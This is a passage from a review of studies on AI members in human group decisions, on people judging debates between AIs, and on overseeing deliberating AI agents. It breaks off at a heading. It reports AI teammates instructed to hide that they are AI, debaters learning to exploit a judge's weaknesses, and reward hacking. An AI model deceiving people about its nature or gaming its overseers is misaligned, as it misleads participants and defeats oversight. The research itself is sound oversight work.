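All of these people had committed to their own answer before seeing any advice. That step helped trainee teachers resist misleading recommendations, but it evidently gives limited protection when three AIs agree. The preparation did not prevent the problem either. Everyone had to get full marks on a quiz about the rules and complete three practice cases with the answers revealed, but people can understand how a session works and still not know when to hold out against a majority.

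However, it made sense to follow a unanimous panel, because the advisers were more accurate when they all agreed. In the car-price experiment, agreement between an AI's separate verdicts did not indicate whether its overall advice was right. People cannot tell whether agreement between AIs is a useful clue without knowing how often the same AIs have agreed and been wrong.

With five advisers, people still became more accurate when one dissented, but not when the panel split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from so many conflicting opinions, and people's confidence fell in two of the three tasks. Another, simpler explanation is that a three-to-two majority is weak evidence, so people had less to gain by following it.

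Another 88 people saw three advisers with names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone. These features did not change how accurate people were or how much they relied on the advice, although one participant said an adviser called William "felt a bit pushy".

### An AI that changes its mind

Group members can also change their minds during a discussion, and an AI's change of mind may influence people as much as its opinion does. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people each discussed a factual statement and a question of values with three AI agents over four rounds of chat. Some people faced three agents that opposed their view. Others had one opponent and two supporters. For the rest, the two supporters switched to the opposing side, one in the third round and one in the fourth.

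On the factual statement, three opponents changed people's opinions fastest and furthest, and a lone opponent changed them least. When the supporters switched sides one by one, people's confidence rose late and ended higher than it did with a lone opponent (*g* = 0.77). People may have treated each switch as new evidence, although the switches provided none because they were scheduled.

On questions of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent, which is mildly reassuring for a group deciding what kind of street it wants. But Lee and Lee measured how far people's views moved, not whether they became more accurate. Three opponents also produce more opposing arguments than one, so the effect is not due only to the number of opponents.

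People's comments show that they tried to interpret the agents' behaviour. Some dismissed the agents that agreed with them as "yes-men" and took the dissenting agent more seriously because it seemed independent. Others grew suspicious when an agent switched position without explaining why. Lee and Lee suggest three interface features, which they did not test: showing whether agents share the same sources, requiring outside evidence before an agent changes its position, and adding a pause for reflection when people converge quickly.

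In Sasaki and Inaba's *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), an AI tried to persuade 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. In three of the four conditions, a second AI called Yuu listened alongside the person and began by expressing doubts. In two of these, Yuu gave in during the third of five turns, and people's acceptance jumped in the same turn. In the other, Yuu stayed unconvinced.

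The results are less simple than the title's suggestion that a persuaded AI brings people along. Part of the jump was a recovery, because Yuu's early doubts had made people less receptive than those without Yuu. By the end, a persuaded Yuu had not shifted attitudes significantly more than having no Yuu at all. The AI peer's clearest effect came when it stayed unpersuaded, as its lasting doubts weakened the argument and reduced the shift by 0.36 points on a five-point scale.

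Some people first had a friendly five-turn chat with Yuu about their habits. Among those who later saw Yuu give in, this chat increased the change in attitude by 0.43 points. A practice round with an AI member therefore carries a risk, since it could strengthen the AI's influence as well as teach people how it works. Sasaki and Inaba studied one person at a time, so their experiment did not test whether the same happens in a group.

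### Supportive and contrarian members

The people facing these panels had no other person to talk to. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, studied 905 people in 572 groups of three, each with zero, one or two AI members. Supportive AIs encouraged the others and looked for agreement, while contrarian AIs questioned assumptions and proposed alternatives. The groups chatted for ten minutes about one of three tasks: ranking salvaged items by their usefulness after a winter plane crash, deciding whom a self-driving car should protect in an accident, or inventing a film plot. Each person also did the task alone before and after the chat.

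The next table shows how groups of two people and one AI differed from groups of three people, in standard deviations. Psychological safety is how safe members feel taking a risk or admitting a mistake in front of the group.

| | Supportive AI | Contrarian AI |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | No clear change | −0.67 |
| Quality of the discussion | +0.59 | −0.86 |
| Improvement in people's own survival ranking | No clear change | +0.85 |

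People felt less safe in groups with a contrarian AI, and raters who did not know which groups had an AI scored those groups' discussions lower. But people in these groups improved more on the survival task, the only task with an expert answer. An organiser who judged the AI by how the discussion went would have removed the member that helped people most on that task. Neither kind of AI clearly improved people's own work on the car and film plot tasks.

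The raters scored each group's chat as a whole, so a supportive AI may have raised the score partly through its own messages. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, looked at what people themselves wrote about the self-driving car. Among 217 students, an average of 86% of a person's claims came with a reason or a qualification when the AI was supportive, compared with 77% with a contrarian AI and 76% with no AI. Whether students changed their choice depended mainly on what they had chosen at the start, and the AI made no clear difference. Jin and colleagues conclude that the AI affected how students discussed the problem more than what they decided.

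*Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that in the survival task, a supportive AI led people to build on one another's ideas, while a contrarian AI led to more open disagreement. People's individual improvement depended on how well they reasoned, not on how much they said.

The three papers' findings are consistent but not independent. The papers share a research team, a platform and two AI personas, report an identical pilot result, and have similar numbers of participants on each task. They may partly describe the same sessions.

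### When nobody says who the AI is

In all three papers, participants thought they were talking to other people because the AI had an ordinary first name, wrote casually with occasional typos, and was instructed never to reveal that it was an AI. At the end of the 905-person study, participants labelled AI teammates as AI in 30.8% of cases and human teammates as AI in 27.6%, so they could barely tell the two apart.

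Yan and colleagues concealed that some members were AI so that those members' ideas would succeed or fail on their merits. If people know that a member is an AI, they may respond to what they expect of AI instead of to what it says. Concealment is a good way to isolate the effect of a member's style, but it doesn't show what happens when people are aware of the AI, which is what an organiser needs to know.

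Telling participants which members are AIs could change the results in either direction. The players in the description game resisted what they took for AI writing, so a labelled AI might have less influence. A contrarian AI might do less harm to the atmosphere if people knew that an organiser had told it to object, but they might also ignore it and lose the benefit. On factual questions, a label could instead make people defer to the AI if they see it as an expert. Yan and colleagues checked whether the effects depended on how well people had spotted the AIs, and the main effects remained. However, those participants were guessing at the end of a session, so the check doesn't show what would happen if people knew from the start.

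Warning a group that some members might be AI may be worse than either identifying the AI members or saying nothing. Chen and colleagues told players only that a partner might be an AI, and players were then less willing to adopt whatever they believed an AI had written. Since people are poor at telling humans from AI, a person who writes formally could lose influence because others mistake them for an AI.

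The evidence therefore supports telling a group exactly which member is the AI, although this is an inference from separate findings. None of these experiments compared the same AI member when it was named, hinted at and hidden. Disclosure also matters because a town can't undo a decision that residents reached while believing they were all neighbours. Researchers, by contrast, can explain the deception to participants afterwards, as Yan and colleagues did without receiving complaints.

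### A group that knew

Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, describe a teaching system that told students which group members were AI. Forty-five engineering and science students met in groups of three, and three AI members and an AI facilitator joined each group. They discussed the ethics of a smart contact lens that records what its wearer sees. The students also learned beforehand that one AI member would argue from care for others, one from duty and one from practicality. The designers presented the agents as fellow students so that participants would challenge them instead of deferring to them as experts.

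The pilot testers knew the agents were AI but still wanted them to talk at roughly a human pace, and they were uncomfortable when many agent messages arrived at once. The designers therefore delayed each message. They first matched the delay to human typing speed, 60 words a minute, but testers found this too slow. The designers then settled on human reading speed, 150 words a minute, so a 30-word message would take 12 seconds to arrive instead of 30.

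Long messages were tiring to read, so the designers limited each one to 150 characters. They also introduced turns for the main part of the discussion. The facilitator gave everyone 15 seconds to raise a hand, then drew a random speaking order. Each agent volunteered about half the time. Testers were content with every rate of volunteering from 20% to 80%, so the speed and length of messages seem to have mattered more to them than how often the agents asked to speak.

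The undercover AIs also had posting limits so that they would pass as people. Each checked the chat about every 25 seconds, posted half the time, and after three messages in a row waited for somebody else to post. That allows about 12 messages in ten minutes. A similar limit would suit an AI that everyone knows is an AI, because people need time to type.

During the pilots, agents sometimes referred to ideas no one had raised or exchanges that had never happened. The designers reduced the randomness of the model's output, and a trained person stood by in every session. In a real decision, an agent could wrongly attribute a concession to someone, so members should know that they can interrupt and correct the AI.

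Seo and colleagues report that the discussions improved students' ethical sensitivity. But students rated their own sensitivity, and every group had AI members, so the improvement might have come from an hour's discussion with anyone. The study is useful evidence about what makes agents tolerable to talk to, but it does not show that slower agents help people reason.

### What to tell the group

Suppose the organiser on the main street adds one AI member to the five residents. On Deliberate Lab, an AI called Anonymous Heron would look like another neighbour. Before the discussion starts, the organiser should tell the residents that Heron is an AI, what instructions it has and whether its vote counts, and should also label it as an AI in the chat.

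If AI agents have a vote, copies of the same model should share one. This follows from arithmetic and doesn't need an experiment. Whether agents should vote at all on questions of values is a matter of principle, and Pressly would exclude them even from the discussion. No experiment has established how many agents can safely take part in the discussion. One is the cautious choice, because people then can't mistake several agreeing agents for several independent opinions. An organiser who wants more could use models from different companies, but would have to test them on past questions to check that they make different mistakes.

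Whether the AI is told to dissent should depend on the question. For the traffic forecast, the organiser could tell the AI to look for objections and tell residents that this is its job. Results from the survival task give some support for having the AI look for objections, but nobody has tested whether telling residents about it spares their feelings. For the question of what the street is for, there is more evidence for a supportive AI that asks people for their reasons, at least with regard to the quality of their arguments.

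Residents should also hear that AIs that agree should not be counted as independent witnesses, and that an AI that changes sides must give the new evidence for the change. Both warnings are sensible, but they might only make people trust every AI less, as the dissenting adviser did. To find out, researchers would have to give the warnings to some groups and not others, and include cases in which the agreeing AIs are right.

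## Can people without expertise judge a debate between AIs?

People usually judge a question more accurately after reading a debate between two AIs than after questioning a single AI that may be arguing for the wrong answer, but their accuracy can still be low. In the most recent large experiment, people with no practice judged debates on questions with two possible answers and were right about 59% of the time. Judges who had practised for weeks and could rely on verified quotations have reached 88%, but nobody has tested how much of their accuracy came from the practice.

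### The protocol, turn by turn

Suppose the five people discussing their main street need to know whether closing it would slow down fire engines. The answer is in a long traffic study that none of them has time to read, but two AIs have read it. If the Owl acts as judge under the protocol that Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the debate goes like this:

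1. The Owl reads the question and two possible answers, and records how likely each one seems.
2. Each AI writes an opening statement for its assigned answer without seeing the other's. It has 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations from the study. The software highlights real quotations, so an AI cannot pass off an invented one.
3. The Owl comments or asks a question, and updates the probabilities, which both AIs can see.
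4. One AI replies, then the other. The Owl sees the replies only when both are ready, because debaters with the wrong answer often take longer and the delay could give them away.
5. The Owl either asks for another round or stops. The last probabilities are the verdict.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer and the judge questions it. In most of these experiments, the AI has to defend the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right half of the time. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could read as much in each round as in a debate. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of how companies already train AI systems. If people rate an AI's answers but can't tell which are true, the AI learns to sound truthful instead of being truthful.

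### Why a lie should lose

The case for debate depends on the claim by Irving and his colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. An AI arguing that fire engines will get through, when the study shows they won't, has to keep every statement consistent with the study, while its opponent only has to expose one that isn't. If false claims keep losing, training AIs to win debates should also train them to avoid making false claims.

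Debate can fail if the judge doesn't recognise a good refutation. It can also fail if a debater builds an argument with so many steps that neither side can point to the faulty one, although both know the conclusion is wrong. Michael and colleagues recount that researchers at OpenAI ran into such "obfuscated arguments" in 2020, in debates about physics puzzles. These arguments were not a significant problem in Michael and colleagues' own debates about short stories.

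In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested how the persuasiveness of AI debaters affects the accuracy of judges. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write up to 32 versions of an argument and had another model choose the one most likely to convince the judge. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the added persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. But the judges became less accurate when the same was done with consultants, which argue for one answer without an opponent.

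This is good evidence for the claim, but it comes from favourable conditions. The debaters were models trained to be honest, and they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Judges could also rely on verified quotations, and AI judges did worse when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations.

### What judges are told, shown and allowed to practise

Michael and colleagues explained to judges how the questions had been written and told them to choose the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. In Irving and colleagues' original proposal, a judge would automatically rule against a debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because honest debaters also make mistakes, such as misreading a passage. Judges still usually ruled against anyone they caught in an obvious lie.

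The judge's screen listed the quotations in the order in which they appeared in the source, next to the transcript. It also showed the score the judge would get if either answer turned out to be right:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × *t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Saying 50% and stopping at once scores −1. A judge who is 80% sure and says so can expect a score of −0.72. One who is 80% sure but says 99% can expect −1.34, because the occasional confident mistake is so costly. The formula therefore rewards honesty about doubt, and the small charge per round discourages judges from prolonging a debate that has stopped telling them anything.

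After each debate, the judge saw the right answer and filled in a form about what had happened. Michael and colleagues gave this feedback so that judges could learn from their mistakes and become as effective as possible.

Khan and colleagues separated training from testing. They recruited 30 people through an annotation company, trained them, and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best. These judges worked through seven batches of questions over five weeks while the researchers refined the experiment. The judges received no feedback during the four-week test that followed.

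Neither experiment included a comparison group that judged without practice. Khan and colleagues' judges may have done well because they had learned to judge or because the researchers had kept the best recruits. Michael and colleagues' participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, were not ordinary citizens either. Twelve of the 19 were on New York University's debate team, and six were members of the research team.

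### Debates about a hidden story

Both experiments used multiple-choice questions about science fiction stories, and almost nobody could guess the answers from general knowledge. The debaters had the full story and the judge saw only what they quoted, to imitate a situation where an expert knows more than the judge.

| Who argued | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
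| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

Earlier experiments with only one or two turns had found no benefit from debate. GPT-4 was also a poor debater in 2023. It kept repeating quotations, and judges could tell more easily when it was defending a wrong answer than when it was defending a correct one. Khan and colleagues used a better model and selected the most persuasive of 16 drafts, and in their experiment debate clearly beat consultancy.

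Judges in the first experiment gave about 24 wrong verdicts on debates between people. In a quarter of these, the judge ended the debate after the opening statements, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and ended the debate immediately. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations, a protocol change that needs no training. Training seems more relevant to the 38% of errors in which the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side.

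Letting judges ask questions made no difference to their accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment, which is surprising, since a judge should know best what is still unclear. However, judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. Among verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, which covered 65% of the questions, 94% were right. In the earlier experiment, judges who were at least 95% sure about a debate between people were right only 88% of the time.

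### Judges who already have a view

People tend to have stronger feelings about COVID-19 than about an obscure science fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about the pandemic, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viruses than surgical ones. From 650 candidates, they chose 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o argued either one side or both over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could ask questions. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after the three rounds.

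| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped people with mainstream views and sceptics by about the same amount. Its advantage over consultancy is clear for the mainstream group but could be due to chance for the sceptics. Consultancy led the mainstream group to abandon a right answer in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate. General outlook mattered less than one might expect. Both groups started with similar accuracy, since knowing that masks work does not tell anyone how well a particular kind works.

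People were overconfident after debate, and more so after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50% every time.

### What if the single AI is usually right?

Consultancy is an easy opponent for debate because the consultant is wrong half of the time. A real assistant gives the answer it has found most likely, and researchers call this version open consultancy. Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much the difference matters. Judges were right in 84% of the sessions where the consultant defended the right answer and in 37% of the others. If a consultant were right in a share *q* of cases and people responded in the same way, their accuracy would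 be

0.37 + 0.47 × *q*.

This exceeds the 70% they achieved with debate once the consultant is right about 70% of the time, and beyond that point copying the consultant would do better still. Current AI systems are probably right about such claims far more often than that. Debate is therefore mainly a safeguard for when an AI may be misleading people, or when nobody knows how often it is right.

In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues examined open consultancy, with discouraging results for the idea that people can check an AI's answer by looking things up. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated which of two answers was right, read an answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the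 time". Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone was right on 75% of the questions, so participants, who each did about 16 hours of research, did no better on average than if they had copied its answers. Their confidence in the AI's answer grew when they read it and again after the research, even when the answer was wrong. It grew less in those cases, so the research was of some use. But several participants wrote that they had decided the AI must be right because they had found nothing to contradict it.

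The list did not help because few of its questions were useful. Legal, medical and Lojban experts reviewed the lists for the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, and thought that only 39% of the questions would help a layperson move towards the truth. A debater arguing for the opposite answer has a reason to supply the evidence that the laypeople failed to find.

Recchia and colleagues tried a minimal debate in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model. People who chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, and those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time. The debate was too short to test the idea, since neither argument included a rebuttal of the other. At the time, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any such protocol had helped human judges do better than open consultancy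 with a leading model.

### 507 people and ten technologies

María Victoria Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent test, reported in October 2026 in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their 507 participants judged statements about ten technologies, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Each person first said which of two general claims was true, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements. For supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the country only funded exploratory research and gave up. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will tend to choose the false statement.

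Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy made three arguments of up to 100 words. Participants were not allowed to look anything up. Most judged a single debate with no practice, so the results show what untrained people can do.

| | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
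| Debate, then a question on a related point | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The gain from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). Consultancy brought no gain, but it raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

#### How large was the gain?

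In the debate group, 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Guessing again could explain only part of this improvement, which would be expected because the group started well below 50%. Of the 23 people who changed their answer, 19 went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Random changes would have produced a split of about 14 to nine.

The people in the last two rows of the table read the same kind of debate and answered again before any discussion, so their answers can be combined. Among all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This 10-point gain (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 16) is a better estimate of the effect of reading one debate than the headline figure of 16 points, which comes from the group that happened to have the lowest initial accuracy.

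The comparison with consultancy is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. A significant change in one group and no significant change in another does not mean that the groups differ significantly. After the session, 57.6% of the debate group and 48.8% of the consultancy group were right. The groups were small, so the confidence interval for that difference runs from about −6 to 24 points, and adding the other debate groups narrows it to about −2 to 22. The earlier experiments make it likely that debate has a real advantage over consultancy, but this experiment does not establish it.

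Carro and colleagues also randomly removed judges from the larger side where the split was uneven, so that roughly half started from a wrong general belief. This affects the overall gain, because judges who started wrong improved most. In the debate group, their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below half, while the others' rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. If four out of five people had started from the right belief, the same rates would have given an overall gain of 12 points instead of 16.

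The paper suggests that the benefit carried over to related questions. People who read a debate on one point and then answered a question on another were right 58.4% of the time, though that result could be due to chance. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field check them.

Accuracy of 59% is low for questions that a quick search could often settle. Khan and colleagues' judges could see which quotations were real, whereas these participants had only the debaters' claims. One debater might cite Concorde's commercial flights and the other might deny that any such aircraft flew reliably. Without an outside source, the judge could only decide which debater sounded more credible. An organiser who wants lay judges should probably give them evidence they can check before worrying about their training.

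### Voting works better than discussing

Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of several judges in two ways. First, they sorted the individual answers of 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and took the majority answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. They also tried weighting each vote by the person's confidence, so that one judge who is 90% confident outweighs two who are 40% confident. With weighting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards, the best result for people in the experiment.

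Arithmetic would predict most of the benefit of combining votes. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right 62.8% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence added little, with 47 groups right (65.3%) compared with 45 (62.5%) without weighting. Weighting could still plausibly help, since people who were more confident after a debate were also more often right, and those at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. But nobody in these groups knew they were voting together, and people who knew might state their confidence differently.

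In the other arrangement, judges talked after the debate in chat rooms of two to four people for 3 to 10 minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Only 13 of the 127 people changed their answer, six to the correct one and seven to an incorrect one, so the discussion is unlikely to improve accuracy by more than about five points. Confidence still rose from 66 to 71.

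In the mixed panels, each person joined two AIs, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, without being told who or what they were. One AI argued for each statement, so people did not face the pressure to conform that several agreeing AIs can create. People's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a net gain of three people out of 105, which could easily be chance. The two AIs became more accurate after the debate, then lost most of that gain in the discussion.

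Discussion probably added so little because all the judges had read the same transcript. Unlike the groups in the hidden-profile task, they had little new information to share. Discussion might help more if each judge questioned the debaters separately or checked a different source.

Panels of only AI judges did not offer a better method. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, group accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models, but these judges also had different invented backgrounds, so it is unclear which kind of variety mattered. For an organiser with a few human judges and limited time, collecting their votes separately is quicker and, on this evidence, at least as accurate.

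### Are AIs better judges?

How well people judge debates compared with AI depends on what the AI judge already knows. On the hidden stories, people were right 88% of the time after a debate, and the best AI judge was right 76% of the time. On COVID-19 claims, people and an AI judge with no special instructions had nearly the same accuracy, at 70.1% and 69.8%. AI judges that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. On Carro and colleagues' ten technologies, most of the larger models were more accurate than people before the debate started, probably because the facts were in their training data.

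Debate then made some of those models more accurate and others less accurate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The order of the arguments also strongly affected small models. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Khan and colleagues found only a slight effect of order on people.

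Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their version of debate, one AI solves a programming or logic problem, and a second AI, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker AI judge reads the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, so neither side had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

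Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Debate made no difference in the other two because the critic was only about as good as the judge at this task. This pattern resembles the condition for complementarity between people and AI.

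The judge also had to check what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts and found that judges in the successful pairings had worked through the problem themselves in almost all of them. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one, because it summarised the critic's opinion instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues present theirs as a hypothesis.

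If the hypothesis also holds for people, the first condition is easy to meet, since lay judges who start at around 50% have plenty to learn from a capable debater. People might learn the second through training. A judge could practise asking what would have to be true for each claim to hold and looking for the quotation that supports it, though this only works if there is something to check.

In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, further rounds after the critic's first statement added nothing. This is compatible with the advice to stop human judges from ending a debate too early, because the critic had already read the solution and its first statement was a rebuttal. In Michael and colleagues' protocol, the opening statements are written separately, so a judge who stops after them has seen no rebuttal.

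Training an AI through debate can take thousands of verdicts, and AI judges are cheap enough to supply them. Carro and colleagues describe two such attempts from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate reduced reward hacking, in which an AI learns to get high marks without doing the task properly. Wells and colleagues found that it improved accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. People have weaknesses too, but if theirs differ from the AI judge's, occasional human verdicts could reveal that the debaters are fooling it.

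### What would show that judges can be trained?

Practised judges have done much better than unpractised ones, but they were tested in separate experiments with different questions and evidence. Researchers could separate the effect of practice from these other differences by randomly assigning people to two kinds of practice. Both groups would judge 40 debates, but only one group would see the right answer after each debate, along with the argument or quotation that should have decided it. Everyone would then judge 40 new debates without feedback.

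The new debates should be on a different subject. Michael and colleagues' judges had to work out which answer the question writer had in mind, so feedback could have taught them how question writers think instead of how to weigh arguments. The Owl could practise on debates about streets that other towns have already closed, then be tested on debates about school budgets.

The trial needs about 65 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point benefit from feedback, assuming judges' true accuracies typically vary by about 8 points around an average of 80%. Each person would spend about 15 hours on it if each debate takes 11 minutes, the average session length in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. A third group of the same size should take the test with open consultancy instead of debate, using the same AI and sources. If trained judges do no better than people who just read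 the AI's own answer, debate is useful only where people have reason to distrust the AI.

Some test debaters should also be better at defending false answers than any the judges have practised with. Michael and colleagues warn that their debaters may have missed the most effective dishonest strategies, which would make the accuracy they measured too high. Judges who have learned to spot clumsy lies may do no better than untrained judges when the lies are skilful.

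It is easier to show that training works on average than to show that a particular judge is dependable. Michael and colleagues' two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between people. Judges who are right 90% of the time would do this about once in 44 attempts, so it is not very surprising for the best two of as many as 19. A town that wanted judges who are right more than 90% of the time would need about 185 test debates, or 34 hours of judging, to have an 80% chance of confirming this for someone whose true accuracy is 95%. It would be more practical to test a panel, with each member judging a share of the debates and the votes counted together, and to repeat the test when a new model replaces the debater.

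## Can people supervise AI agents that deliberate among themselves?

There is little evidence so far that people can effectively supervise AI agents that deliberate among themselves. In the closest experiment, people checking an AI agent's finished work missed almost half of the wrong results, and a redesigned display made them more confident without helping them catch more errors. There is no known published test of trained overseers. Researchers know more about how groups of agents go wrong, which can help overseers decide what to check.

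### How agents reach an answer together

Suppose the town asks three AI agents whether closing its main street would slow down fire engines, and appoints an official to oversee them. Each agent first answers alone, then reads the other two agents' answers and reasons, criticises them, and keeps or revises its own answer. After a set number of rounds, a majority vote or another rule decides the result. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) studies this process with logic puzzles and warns that an eloquent agent with the wrong answer can sway the others.

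In what researchers call "multi-agent debate", AI agents write arguments for one another and need no human judge. By contrast, the people whose accuracy improved in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* read arguments written for them.

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of the method with simpler ways of using the same model. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy on seven sets of text questions.

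| How the model answered | Right |
|---|---|
| One answer | 66.2% |
| Five separate answers and a majority vote | 68.2% |
| Three agents that share answers and revise them | 68.7% |
| The same, with a different reasoning method for each agent | 64.9% |
| Two agents on opposing sides | 60.1% |

Across the five models tested on these questions, the best version of deliberation scored between 0.2 points lower and 1.3 points higher than a vote among separate answers. With every model, putting agents on opposing sides scored lower than asking the model once. These models are small and old, and stronger ones may gain more from deliberation. But a vote is still the better option to try first, because people have no conversation to supervise and can see any disagreement among the answers.

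### Why the discussion is hard to follow

Transcripts of agents' discussions are long. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of five agents that had to find how many times a certain New York Yankees player batted in 1977. The agents exchanged 71 messages and gave a wrong answer. Their 6,368-word log would take about 27 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Developers of such systems told the researchers that 50 to more than 100 wordy messages per task were normal, and that they usually read them afterwards in a single text file.

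Agents also write faster than people can read, but a whole task can take long enough that the overseer turns to something else. An overseer who comes back after ten minutes has to work out what has changed and why.

Agreement among the agents causes a different problem. Suppose the first agent misreads the traffic study and reports no delay. The second had found a delay of 40 seconds but drops that finding after reading the first agent's confident explanation. The third had no view and adopts the majority's. The official now sees three agents agreeing, each with reasons, but all the reasons depend on one misreading. This can happen even when the agents are not copies of one another, because discussion can remove their disagreement.

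### What an overseer has to catch

Li, Duan and colleagues examined 100 wrong results by hand. In 65, the agents had reinforced one another's mistakes. In 17, the right answer appeared in the discussion but was not chosen as the final answer. In the other 18, either a correct agent gave in to the group or the discussion deteriorated as it became repetitive and its format drifted.

An official who reads carefully might correct many of the 17, since the right answer is among those offered. The 65 are harder to correct because comparing the agents' arguments will not help much when they all rest on the same mistake. The official needs information from outside the discussion, such as the traffic study itself or a call to the fire station.

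*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed discussions on subjects including medicine, finance, coding and ethics, and compared them with 500 that reached the right answer. Language models labelled the errors, and their labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on a sample of 200 failures.

| Error in the discussion | Ended right | Ended wrong |
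|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of evidence or tools | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

Spotting a mistake is a poor reason to stop the agents. About 91% of the successful discussions contained at least one error, so an official who intervened at every error would interrupt nearly all of them. Failed discussions differed mainly in what the agents did after a mistake.

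The second round, when agents first see one another's answers, matters most. Individual reasoning errors are most common in the first round, errors in how the group reaches agreement increase in the second, and later rounds contain more failed corrections. Pitre and colleagues' figures imply that groups starting with a wrong majority corrected themselves about a third of the time, while groups starting with a right majority kept it about nine times in ten. The group suppressed a correct minority in 13.5% of discussions, and a correct minority changed the result in 5.8%. On ethics questions, the figures were 28.8% and 1.9%.

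Some failures can be prevented before the discussion starts by giving agents a way to retrieve evidence. On questions that require combining several facts, this cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. An official with a limited budget should spend it on getting the agents the right documents rather than on adding more agents.

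### Warnings one round ahead

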